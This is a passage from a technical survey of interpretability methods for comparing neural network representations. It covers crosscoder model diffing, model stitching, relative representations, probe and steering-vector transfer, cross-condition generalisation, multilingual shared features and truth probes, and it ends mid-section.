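Training a single dictionary on several models at once avoids the matching step. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder for this purpose, in a note that they describe as preliminary. A crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same text and produces one list of feature activations $f_j$. It then reconstructs each model with its own set of directions:

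$$\hat{x}^{A} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{A} + b^A, \qquad \hat{x}^{B} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{B} + b^B.$$

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise decodes one set of concepts into the activations of every model in a group. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders on snapshots of one model to follow features as they form.

Feature $j$ has the same activation in both models by construction, so that agreement is not a finding. The evidence lies in the lengths of the two directions. If $d_j^A$ is nearly zero, feature $j$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction of A, and researchers have taken this to mean that A lacks the feature. For a base model and the chat model that developers made from it by fine-tuning, the usual score is

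$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

Scores near 0.5 count as shared, and scores from 0.9 to 1 count as exclusive to the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a crosscoder with an L1 penalty can produce a score of 1 for a feature that both models have. The penalty for each feature is $\lambda f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength, and it causes two problems.

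The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's. With $f_j=1$, training sets each length $w$ to minimise $(s-w)^2+\lambda w$, where $s$ is the true contribution. The minimum is at $w=s-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.6$, the lengths are 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so $\Delta$ is 1 instead of the correct 0.85, and the concept looks entirely new.

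Latent decoupling can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent the concept with one shared feature, or with two features that activate together, one exclusive to the base model and the other to the chat model. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases, so it does not favour the shared feature, which is the correct description.

Minder and colleagues use latent scaling to check whether a supposedly chat-only feature is also in the base model. They find the multiple $\beta$ of $f_j d_j^{\text{chat}}$ that best fits the base model's activations, then divide it by the corresponding $\beta$ for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They detect shrinkage by applying the check to the crosscoder's reconstruction errors, and decoupling by applying it to the reconstructions.

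In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed the check. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of text. BatchTopK puts no direct penalty on the lengths, and splitting a concept in two uses two of the kept features instead of one. The new crosscoder labelled fewer features as exclusive, but most of those passed. Several were easy to interpret, including one that responds when the user states something false.

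The researchers also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, ranking by latent scaling picked out the features that mattered, but ranking by $\Delta$ did not. Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over full responses. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

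In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features tend to be active often and hard to interpret. Artefacts may partly explain this. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, the features with the worst artefacts were also the least interpretable. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead fine-tune an SAE that they had already trained on the original model, so each feature has a known starting point.

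BatchTopK may introduce the opposite bias. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues that standard crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that reduces the error in both models helps more than a feature that reduces it in only one. Since BatchTopK fixes the number of feature activations in each batch, this preference could hide real differences between the models. The number of shared features found therefore depends partly on the training rule, and changing the rule can raise or lower it.

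The clear division into shared and exclusive features may also be specific to fine-tuning. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights. The crosscoder found 18,940 features with $\Delta$ between 0.3 and 0.7, but the scores did not form three clear groups. For some of these features, the two models' directions were exact opposites.

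## Swapping parts between networks

A fitted map can reproduce most of a network's activations and still lose a small part that the later layers depend on. Researchers can test for this loss with model stitching. They use a simple connector to join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, then measure how well the combined network performs. If it performs well, the early layers hold the information that the late layers depend on, and the connector can convert it into a form they can use.

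### How stitching works

Call the network that provides the early layers the sender and the one that provides the late layers the receiver. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train both networks and freeze their weights.
2. Run each input through the sender up to layer $\ell$, then through a small connector, then through the receiver's layers after $\ell$.
3. Train only the connector, using the receiver's task.
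4. Test the combined network on new inputs and compare its error with the receiver's own.
5. Repeat everything with an untrained sender.

For sender A and receiver B, the result is the stitching penalty,

$$\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\big(B_{>\ell}\circ s\circ A_{\le \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(B),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of connectors that the researchers allow. A penalty near zero means that the receiver does as well with the sender's early layers as with its own.

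Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They connected the early layers of each of three image classifiers to the late layers of AlexNet, which misclassified 43% of ImageNet photographs on its own. Without a connector between the two parts, the error was above 99%. A connector after the first convolutional layer brought it back to 43% for all three classifiers. With the connector after the fifth, the error was 50% when the early layers came from a classifier trained on ImageNet and 65% when they came from one trained on photographs of places. The later layers were therefore less interchangeable, especially between networks trained on different tasks.

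Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, applied the method much more widely. For each of six architectures, they trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and could stitch each pair at every layer with at most about 3 percentage points of extra error. On ImageNet, they could also stitch networks that had learned from unlabelled images into one trained with labels, with up to 5 points of extra error. Stitching from untrained networks worked badly, especially at later layers.

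Stitching can work well when CKA is low and fail when CKA is high. Between one network trained with labels and another trained without them, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues point out that adding a thousand random units to a layer lowers its CKA, although a connector can give those units zero weight. Shuffling the positions in an image leaves CKA unchanged, but their connector could not undo the shuffle because it was a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the channels at every position.

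Unlike CKA, stitching gives different results depending on which network supplies the early layers. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues took this as evidence that better networks learn better versions of the same representation.

### Colours in a digit classifier

All of these conclusions depend on the connector adding little computation of its own. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), the connector must be flexible enough for a non-trivial map, but must not give the combined network more capacity than its two halves have. Without such a limit, the test can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one, as Bansal and colleagues found when they fine-tuned all of the receiver's layers.

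But even a linear connector has a lot of freedom if the task has few classes. Suppose the sender's activations form ten tight clusters, one per class, and the ten cluster centres are linearly independent. Then we can choose any ten points and find a linear map that sends the centres to them, just as a linear map could turn network E's responses to three photographs into F's or G's. The connector can therefore move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives it the right label, regardless of what information the sender used to form the clusters.

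*Model Stitching* (2023) found that late layers could replace much earlier ones with high accuracy, an early sign of a problem with this kind of test. The result was surprising because the usual view is that a classifier discards detail from layer to layer.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, then tested the problem directly. Their receiver classified greyscale handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 99.0% accuracy. Their sender had been trained only to classify plain coloured squares. They gave each colour a digit's label, such as 0 for red, and trained the connector on the coloured squares. The combined network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried.

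Smith and colleagues also replaced the sender with noise, by drawing ten random vectors and scattering 6,000 samples around each. This worked in a digit classifier too. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, clustered noise gave less than 5% accuracy at the first two stitching points but 97% to 100% at the four later ones. The network's accuracy on its own task was 76%. In another experiment, they stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the connector to shift every label by one, so that a 7 came out as an 8. This also worked, especially at later layers.

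In these experiments the connector's task differed from the receiver's original one, which is unusual for stitching. Smith and colleagues chose this design because the result of their more conventional experiment was ambiguous. In that experiment, each digit always had the same background colour, and a sender trained to recognise colours worked well in a receiver trained to recognise shapes. But the sender might have passed the digit's shape along without using it. The coloured squares contained no shape to pass along, which rules out this explanation.

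The untrained sender in step 5 does not answer this objection, because it shows only that the connector can't create well-separated classes when the sender has none. The senders in Smith and colleagues' experiment already had them. When Smith and colleagues added more noise around each cluster, accuracy fell, as their explanation predicts.

The clustering objection is strongest for late layers, where classifiers separate the classes well. Early layers usually don't, so low penalties there are harder to explain by clustering. But untrained senders also have their lowest penalties at early layers. The most informative results are therefore low penalties at layers where an untrained sender fails and the classes are still mixed.

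Harder tasks, such as those with more classes, also constrain the connector more. A linear connector can place roughly as many cluster centres independently as the sender has units. The last block of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so a connector from it could place the centres of all 1,000 ImageNet classes independently. Predicting the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands would constrain a connector between language models much more.

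Another control, called direct matching, is to train the connector to reproduce the receiver's normal activations for the same input instead of the correct label. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) examines this approach. The two training targets can give very different results. When Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps within AlexNet to compensate for vertically flipped images, maps trained on labels classified better from the third convolutional layer onward, but maps trained on activations reproduced the activations more closely. A colour-based sender could match a digit classifier's average activation for 7s, but not the differences between individual handwritten 7s.

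Researchers can also test the combined network on inputs that separate the possible cues, such as digits on randomly coloured backgrounds. A sender that encodes only colour would then fail. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* likewise attributes Smith and colleagues' results to stitching's failure to detect each network's invariances, the input changes that do not affect it.

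A high stitching penalty does not prove that two networks' representations differ, because training may have failed to find a good connector. If the stitched network is more accurate than the receiver, that does not show that the sender's representation is better, because Smith and colleagues found pairs of networks in which stitching raised accuracy in both directions.

### Replacing the connector with anchors

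Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, remove the trained connector altogether. They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its similarity to each of them. If $e_x$ is a network's activation vector for input $x$ and $a_1,\ldots,a_k$ are the anchors, the relative representation is

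$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\, \ldots,\, \cos(e_x, e_{a_k})\big).$$

Two networks now have the same number of coordinates whatever their widths, and each coordinate refers to the same anchor in both. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling a network's activations doesn't change its coordinates, but shifting the activations does.

Suppose inputs 1 and 2 are the anchors for networks A and B. Relative to these anchors, input 3 has the coordinates (−1, 0) in both networks, although A represents it as (−1, 0) and B as (−0.71, −0.71). Network C, which triples A's second unit, also gives (−1, 0), but only because input 3 lies on an axis. An input that A represents as (0.71, 0.71) has the coordinates (0.71, 0.71) in A and (0.32, 0.95) in C.

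To stitch networks this way, Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on one encoder's relative representations, then gave it another encoder's relative representations without further training. They tried this with four language models from the BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa families. The scores below are F1, a measure similar to accuracy with a maximum of 100.

| Task | Ordinary activations, own encoder | Ordinary activations, swapped | Relative representation, own encoder | Relative representation, swapped |
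|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question (TREC) | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| Topic (DBpedia) | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
| Star rating (Amazon) | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |

Relative representations are slightly less accurate than ordinary ones when no parts are swapped, but much more accurate after a swap. Swapping still reduces their accuracy substantially, and the DBpedia score varied widely between runs. The method also worked across languages if the anchors were translations of one another. A classifier trained to tell positive from negative English reviews scored 90 on English, 83 with a Spanish encoder and 66 with a Japanese one.

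Since no connector learns the task, the anchors rule out the label-shifting trick, but the two networks may still be using different cues. If every 7 in the data is on a green background, a network that registers only colour and one that registers shape will both place a new 7 close to the anchors that are 7s and far from the rest, so their relative representations could agree well.

### Moving probes and steering vectors

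Researchers can also transfer a probe, which is smaller than half a network. The transfer succeeds if the probe predicts the same property from a second model's representations without being retrained on that model's labels.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) use anchors to transfer probes between language models. They join a model's activations from all layers into one long vector, so they don't need to match layers between models. They compute the angle between this vector and the corresponding vector for each of 300 or 600 anchors, train a probe on one model's angles, and apply it unchanged to another's. They score probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 50%.

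On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance performance of probes trained on the target model, but results varied widely. On two-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, transferred probes predicting the correct answer scored 95.9%, compared with 96.2% for probes trained on the target model. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the scores were 72.5% and 89.1%, so the transferred probes kept only 58% of the above-chance performance. The target models did encode the TruthfulQA answers, since probes trained on them could predict those answers, but apparently in a different arrangement relative to the anchors.

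Researchers can instead fit a linear map between the models' activations on ordinary text. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards some concept, such as a positive tone. The simplest kind is the difference between the model's average activations for positive and negative texts. Probes and steering vectors are both lists of weights over units, but moving them from model A to model B requires different rules.

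Suppose $h_B \approx M_{A\to B}h_A + b$. A steering vector $\delta$ is a difference between two activations, so the constant $b$ cancels, and the vector becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A probe instead computes a score $w^\top h_A$. To get that score from B, we substitute $h_A \approx M_{B\to A}h_B + b'$, which gives

$$w^\top h_A \approx (M_{B\to A}^\top w)^\top h_B + \text{constant}.$$

The new probe is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w$. Steering vectors transfer differently. In the move from A to the stretched network C, the probe that adds A's two units gets weights (1, 1/3), as before, but a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 3). The rules for probes and steering vectors agree if the map is a rotation. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes steering large models with vectors from small ones, also adds the constant to the transferred vector. This shifts every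 steering vector by the same amount, whatever the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compare how well probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment transfer between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps between models on neutral sentences and compared steering vectors at strengths that disturbed the target model's predictions on neutral text equally. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes kept of their performance in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

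Even within one model, the best probe was not the best steering vector. A good probe avoids directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, because that variation adds noise to the score. Steering usually worked better with directions closer to the plain difference between class averages. Two models may therefore be more similar in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be produced.

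An informal test on smaller models (1 to 3 billion parameters) had more mixed results. A probe for sports news transferred between two Llama models was 97% accurate, close to the 98.6% of the target model's own probe. The sports probe was only 71% accurate when transferred between Gemma and Qwen, and a sentiment probe transferred between them was near chance. The test used few models and transferred probes between only one pair from different families, so it can't show whether model size explains why its results differ from Sadeghi and Becker's.

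More evidence favours transfer within a model family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to an 8-billion-parameter one, where they usually had similar effects. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that probes for predicting which reasoning steps are important transferred better among DeepSeek models than across families. How well steering vectors transfer can also depend on the concept. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that switch a model's output language transferred well for some languages and badly for others, with better results for more frequent ones.

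When a probe transfers successfully, the map aligns directions that carry the property, or something correlated with it, in both models. Successful steering adds causal evidence, because the direction changes the target's output. Neither result shows that the representations agree in other respects. Researchers need controls like those in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) to show that the particular direction matters. The paper fits a rotation on some concepts and uses it to transfer steering vectors for others. It then compares the effects of the transferred vectors with those of the target's own vectors, random directions, and vectors transferred by a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs.

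A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important* notes that a map between networks can give a high cosine similarity overall and still miss the few directions that a probe uses.

### The same answers by different algorithms

Transferring a steering vector tests only one direction, not whether two models reach their outputs by the same steps. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built networks whose steps are known. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and converted each into a transformer. They then made 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so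 accuracy doesn't show which algorithm a network uses.

Sun and Toneva's test, Congruity, uses the variants as a baseline. Suppose we want to compare networks 1 and 2. We take two variants of network 1 and one of network 2, and check whether the first variant is closer to its sibling or to the variant of network 2. Closeness here means how well a linear map turns one network's hidden activations into the other's. If both networks use the same algorithm, the sibling should be closer only about half the time. The procedure repeats this $n$ times from each side, counts the total number of times $s$ that the sibling is closer, and computes

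$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the sibling wins half of the $2n$ comparisons, the score is 1. If it always wins, the score is 0.

Congruity was high for variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The baseline matters because the same algorithm can produce quite different activations. A raw similarity score could not show whether two networks differ more than two versions of one algorithm usually do.

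Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on a task that requires working out which of two people receives an object. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different components for this task. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, in line with those findings.

The test requires knowing which components matter, though not how to describe the algorithm. Sun and Toneva made their GPT-2 and Pythia variants by altering components that the earlier studies had found irrelevant to the task. If those studies missed a component, some variants might no longer use the original algorithm. Two of the smaller Pythia models also had unexpectedly high scores with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva have no firm explanation for those scores.

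## Testing whether one network codes a concept the same way across inputs

A language model that answers a question in both English and French might represent the question the same way in both languages or use a separate code for each. To test this, researchers give the network inputs that share one property and as little else as possible. The main experimental designs come from neuroscience, where researchers ask the same question about brain regions.

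### Repeating a property

Neurons often respond less to something they have just responded to, an effect known as adaptation or repetition suppression. *Repetition suppression* explains that fMRI researchers use this effect by comparing the response to stimulus X after another X with the response to X after Y. A voxel can respond equally strongly to X and Y even if different neurons respond to each. But if Y lowers the response to a following X, some of the same neurons probably respond to both. In primary visual cortex, for example, a striped pattern lowers the response to the next one, and the drop shrinks as the angle between the two patterns' stripes grows.

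To test for a shared code, researchers repeat one property and change the rest. In *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, objects had positions on two separate maps. When an object from one map followed an object from the other, activity in medial prefrontal cortex depended on the distance between their positions, each taken from the object's own map. This suggests that the region uses a shared code for position across the two maps.

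The main objection is that a region can inherit adaptation from earlier areas. *Spatial specificity and inheritance of adaptation in human visual cortex* reports that selective adaptation in primary visual cortex is passed on to almost all later visual areas. A later area may therefore respond less only because its input is weaker. This could explain why adaptation to shapes in monkey inferotemporal cortex is much more sharply tuned than the neurons' responses. *Adaptation of the inferior temporal neurons and efficient visual processing* also notes that the fMRI signal is too slow to separate changes within an area from changes that arrive from elsewhere.

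Alink, Abdulrahman and Henson (2018), in *Forward models demonstrate that repetition suppression is best modelled*, simulated several possible mechanisms and found that only "local scaling" fitted the data from two experiments. "Local" refers to neurons that prefer stimuli similar to the repeated one, not to neurons in one place. The result supports the link between adaptation and what neurons are tuned to, but it does not resolve the inheritance objection. That objection is weaker for the map experiment because a ring and a bed share few visual features, although the region could still have inherited the effect from another area that codes position.

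A frozen image-classification network responds to a photograph the same way regardless of which inputs came before it, so adaptation has no direct counterpart there. The designs that carried over to artificial networks use classifiers instead of adaptation.

### Training under one condition and testing under another

In cross-classification, a researcher might train a classifier to tell apples from bananas using activity in a brain region while people look at the fruit, then test it on activity in the same region while people touch the fruit. If the classifier still works, the region codes each fruit similarly in vision and touch.

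Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, stress that classifiers can succeed on a brain region's activity within each of two conditions but fail when trained on one and tested on the other. In a 2008 experiment, people either made or watched the three gestures from rock, paper, scissors. Classifiers could identify the gesture from activity in the anterior intraparietal sulcus in both cases, but a classifier trained on one case performed at chance on the other. The region might contain two intermingled groups of neurons, one for making gestures and one for watching them.

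A later team did find transfer between performed and observed actions in that region, which Kaplan and colleagues suggest was due to a better method of selecting voxels. The voxels that best separate apples from bananas in vision may not be the ones whose pattern carries over to touch, so selecting voxels within one condition can exclude those that carry a shared code. The direction of training also matters. In another experiment, a classifier trained on imagined actions worked on performed ones, but not the other way round, so Kaplan and colleagues recommend reporting both directions.

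*Resolving the neural dynamics of visual and auditory scene processing* describes the usual interpretation of successful transfer, which is that the code tolerates whatever differs between the training and test conditions. But the classifier may be using something other than the labeled property, because any cue that accompanies that property in both conditions will also let the classifier transfer.

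For example, in *Bipartite functional fractionation within the neural system for social cognition*, cue words told people whom to think about. "Mother" is one word and "Present Self" is two, so a classifier could have told them apart by length. The researchers checked that it still worked when the lengths matched. They also trained it to separate "Present Self" from "Past Self" and tested it on "Mother" and "Queen", which look different but also contrast someone close with someone distant.

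Randomising is a stronger safeguard, where possible. *Reasoning with programs in replay* randomly assigned objects to mental operations for each participant, so an object's appearance could not be consistently paired with an operation. A classifier that transferred between objects had to be using the operation. Researchers can't do this for truth or grammar because they can't randomly assign which sentences are true or grammatical.

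### Four points and two geometries

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned this kind of transfer into a general measure called cross-condition generalisation performance. They train a linear classifier on some conditions, test it on conditions left out of training, and average its accuracy over all the ways of choosing which conditions to leave out. The usual test on held-out data instead uses new examples from the same conditions as the training examples.

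Suppose that two properties, A and B, each have the value 0 or 1. A could be whether a word means "cat" or "dog", and B whether it is English or French. A network with three units represents the four combinations as follows, where $c$ is a number that we can vary:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1 | 1 | $c$ |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | −1 | $-c$ |
| A = 0, B = 0 | −1 | 1 | $-c$ |
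| A = 0, B = 1 | −1 | −1 | $c$ |

Unit 1 codes A and unit 2 codes B. Unit 3's activation increases with A when B is 0 and decreases with A when B is 1.

If $c=0$, the four points form a square. When B is 0, the two points differ only in unit 1, so a probe for A puts all its weight on unit 1. The same probe works when B is 1.

If $c=1$, the points are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and every point is equally far from every other. A is still perfectly readable, because unit 1 has not changed. But units 1 and 3 both change by 2 between the first and third points, so a probe trained only on those points adds the two units. It scores 2 and −2 on its training points but 0 on both of the others, so it does no better than chance on them.

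Bernardi and colleagues' second measure, the parallelism score, describes the geometry without testing a probe. Take the vector that leads from A = 0 to A = 1 while B is 0, and the same vector while B is 1. In the example these are $(2, 0, 2c)$ and $(2, 0, -2c)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2}.$$

With more than four conditions there are several ways to pair up the points, and Bernardi and colleagues report the highest score.

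| $c$ | Parallelism score | Probe for A trained on all four points | Probe trained at B = 0, tested at B = 1 | Can a linear probe read whether A equals B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Right | Right | No |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Right | Right | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Right | Chance | Yes |
| 2 | −0.6 | Right | Always wrong | Yes |

At $c=0.5$, the network has most of the benefits of both geometries, since a probe for A transfers and a probe can read out every way of splitting the points in half. At $c=2$, the transferred probe gets both test points wrong, even though unit 1 codes A exactly as it did in the square. Truth probes often score below chance, which is easy to mistake for a sign that a model has lost or inverted the information.

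### The measures in monkeys and in a digit classifier

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that had learned to respond to four images. Every 50 to 70 trials, the task switched without warning between two contexts, which changed the correct responses. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. A linear classifier could decode nearly all 35 splits from the neurons' activity, so being able to decode a split was little evidence that it mattered for the task.

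The new measures were more selective. Just before an image appeared, the context could be decoded from the anterior cingulate cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, and cross-condition performance was about 0.8. After the image appeared, the context could be decoded about as accurately from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but cross-condition performance there was at chance, as in the example with $c=1$.

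Cross-condition performance for context was also lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.07 to 0.11 depending on the area. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.05 to 0.07, nearly as much in two of the three areas, but its estimates were about three times as noisy and the drop was not significant. The difference in significance is therefore weak evidence that errors affected the two measures differently.

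An artificial network provides the clearest demonstration because its training objective is known. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. All 35 ways of splitting the digits into two equal groups could be decoded almost perfectly from the last hidden layer, but cross-condition performance was above chance only for the two splits the network had learned to report. Networks can also develop such codes without being trained on each variable separately. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* describes networks that learned many yes-or-no tasks, each depending on a random mix of underlying variables, and developed codes for the individual variables that generalized across conditions.

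### Concepts across languages

Kaplan and colleagues describe a study of bilingual people in which a classifier trained to identify objects from brain responses to the objects' Portuguese names also worked on responses to their English names, and vice versa. Researchers have also asked whether language models code a concept the same way across languages. Unlike the brain researchers, they can change the activations and observe the effect.

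Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. They used Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya 23 8B, built for those 23 languages. For each property in each language, they trained a probe on a middle layer and listed the 32 sparse-autoencoder features that most influenced the probe. For each pair of languages, they then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either. The overlap reached 50%, which means the two lists shared about 21 features. One feature was on the list for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

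Two random lists from a dictionary of more than 20,000 features would rarely share even one, so chance does not explain the overlap. But the shared features are not always specific to one grammatical property. The feature sets for different properties also overlapped, by 14% on average and by 41% for singular and masculine, which languages often express in a single word such as the French *il*. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the dictionaries on mostly English text, which could favour features that English uses, though they checked that the dictionaries reconstruct other languages well.

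Removing the features that at least two languages shared cut the probes' performance in Llama 3 to 61% on average, close to chance. This shows that the probes depended on shared features, but the model itself might not use them. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore changed single features while Llama 3 was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to turn a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, and it rarely affected the other properties. For some properties, changing one feature was not enough. They also had to push features well beyond their normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense.

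Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used neither probes nor a dictionary. They gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts, for instance one asking for the German word for "book" in Italian and one asking for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. While the model processed the second prompt, they replaced its activations at the last token of the prompt with those from the first, one layer at a time. The result depended on the layer:

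- Up to layer 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese.
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian.
- In later layers, it answered "book" in Italian.

The model therefore determined the output language before the concept. This order could arise if the model represents the concept separately from the language, or if it represents something like "book-in-German" and translates it through a mechanism specific to German and Italian.

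To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" over five prompts with different input and output languages, then inserted the average at the word to be translated. If an activation is roughly a concept part plus a language part,

$$h(\text{book, German}) \approx z_{\text{book}} + z_{\text{German}},$$

averaging keeps the concept part and blurs the language part. This is the square again, since changing the language adds the same vector whatever the concept. If concept and language are fused, the average is a jumble of five codes and translation should get worse. In fact the correct Chinese word became more likely. Averaging over different prompts in one pair of languages did not help, so the gain did not come simply from averaging away noise.

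The experiment gave the same result in several other models. Averaging could also work if the codes differed only slightly between languages, so the experiment is better evidence against separate codes than for a single shared one. Dumas and colleagues caution that they tested only very simple concepts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025) reported similar findings for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features were active for the same content in English, French and Chinese. According to an independent review of the paper, these features were mostly in the middle layers, and there were more of them than in smaller models. The researchers could also swap parts of a request, such as asking for a synonym instead of an antonym, and the swap needed about the same strength in each language. That strength was about four times the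 features' normal activation, so the features probably capture only part of the mechanism.

Overlap scores like these need a baseline, because some features are active on almost any text. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, noticed that the overlap between a text and its translation grows with the length of the text, which could just mean that such features accumulate. They compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with those of the French translations, and the last sentences usually overlapped more. For unrelated English and French paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first, so the growth seems to depend on shared meaning. Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat this result as preliminary.

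A model trained mostly on English might share features across languages because it processes other languages through English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested this by training models on different mixes of languages, and found that shared representations formed even when no language dominated the mix.

### Truth in different kinds of statement

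A truth probe predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Researchers disagree about whether such probes find a general code for truth. The disagreement began with the finding that probes trained on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones.

The four-point example shows how this can happen if A is whether the statement is true and B is whether it is negated. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a 2024 study found that a direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes a general truth direction (like unit 1) with one that depends on negation (like unit 3). Adding negated statements to the training data separates them.

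Word association may be one source of the second direction. "Paris" and "France" go together in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe that detects association would transfer well from geography to chemistry as long as every statement was affirmative, but it would give the wrong answers on negated statements. Researchers who tested only affirmative statements could easily mistake this association for a general code for truth.

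The same confusion arises with instructions to lie. A probe trained on prompts that ask for honest answers can learn either the true answer or the answer the prompt calls for, because the two are the same. When the prompt asks for lies, they differ, and a probe that learned the answer the prompt calls for scores below chance at identifying the true one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends applying one frozen probe in both conditions and also reporting results from a refitted probe. If the refitted probe succeeds where the frozen one fails, the network still encodes the truth, but in a different arrangement.

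Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran one of the broadest tests. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The researchers then tried two kinds of lying:

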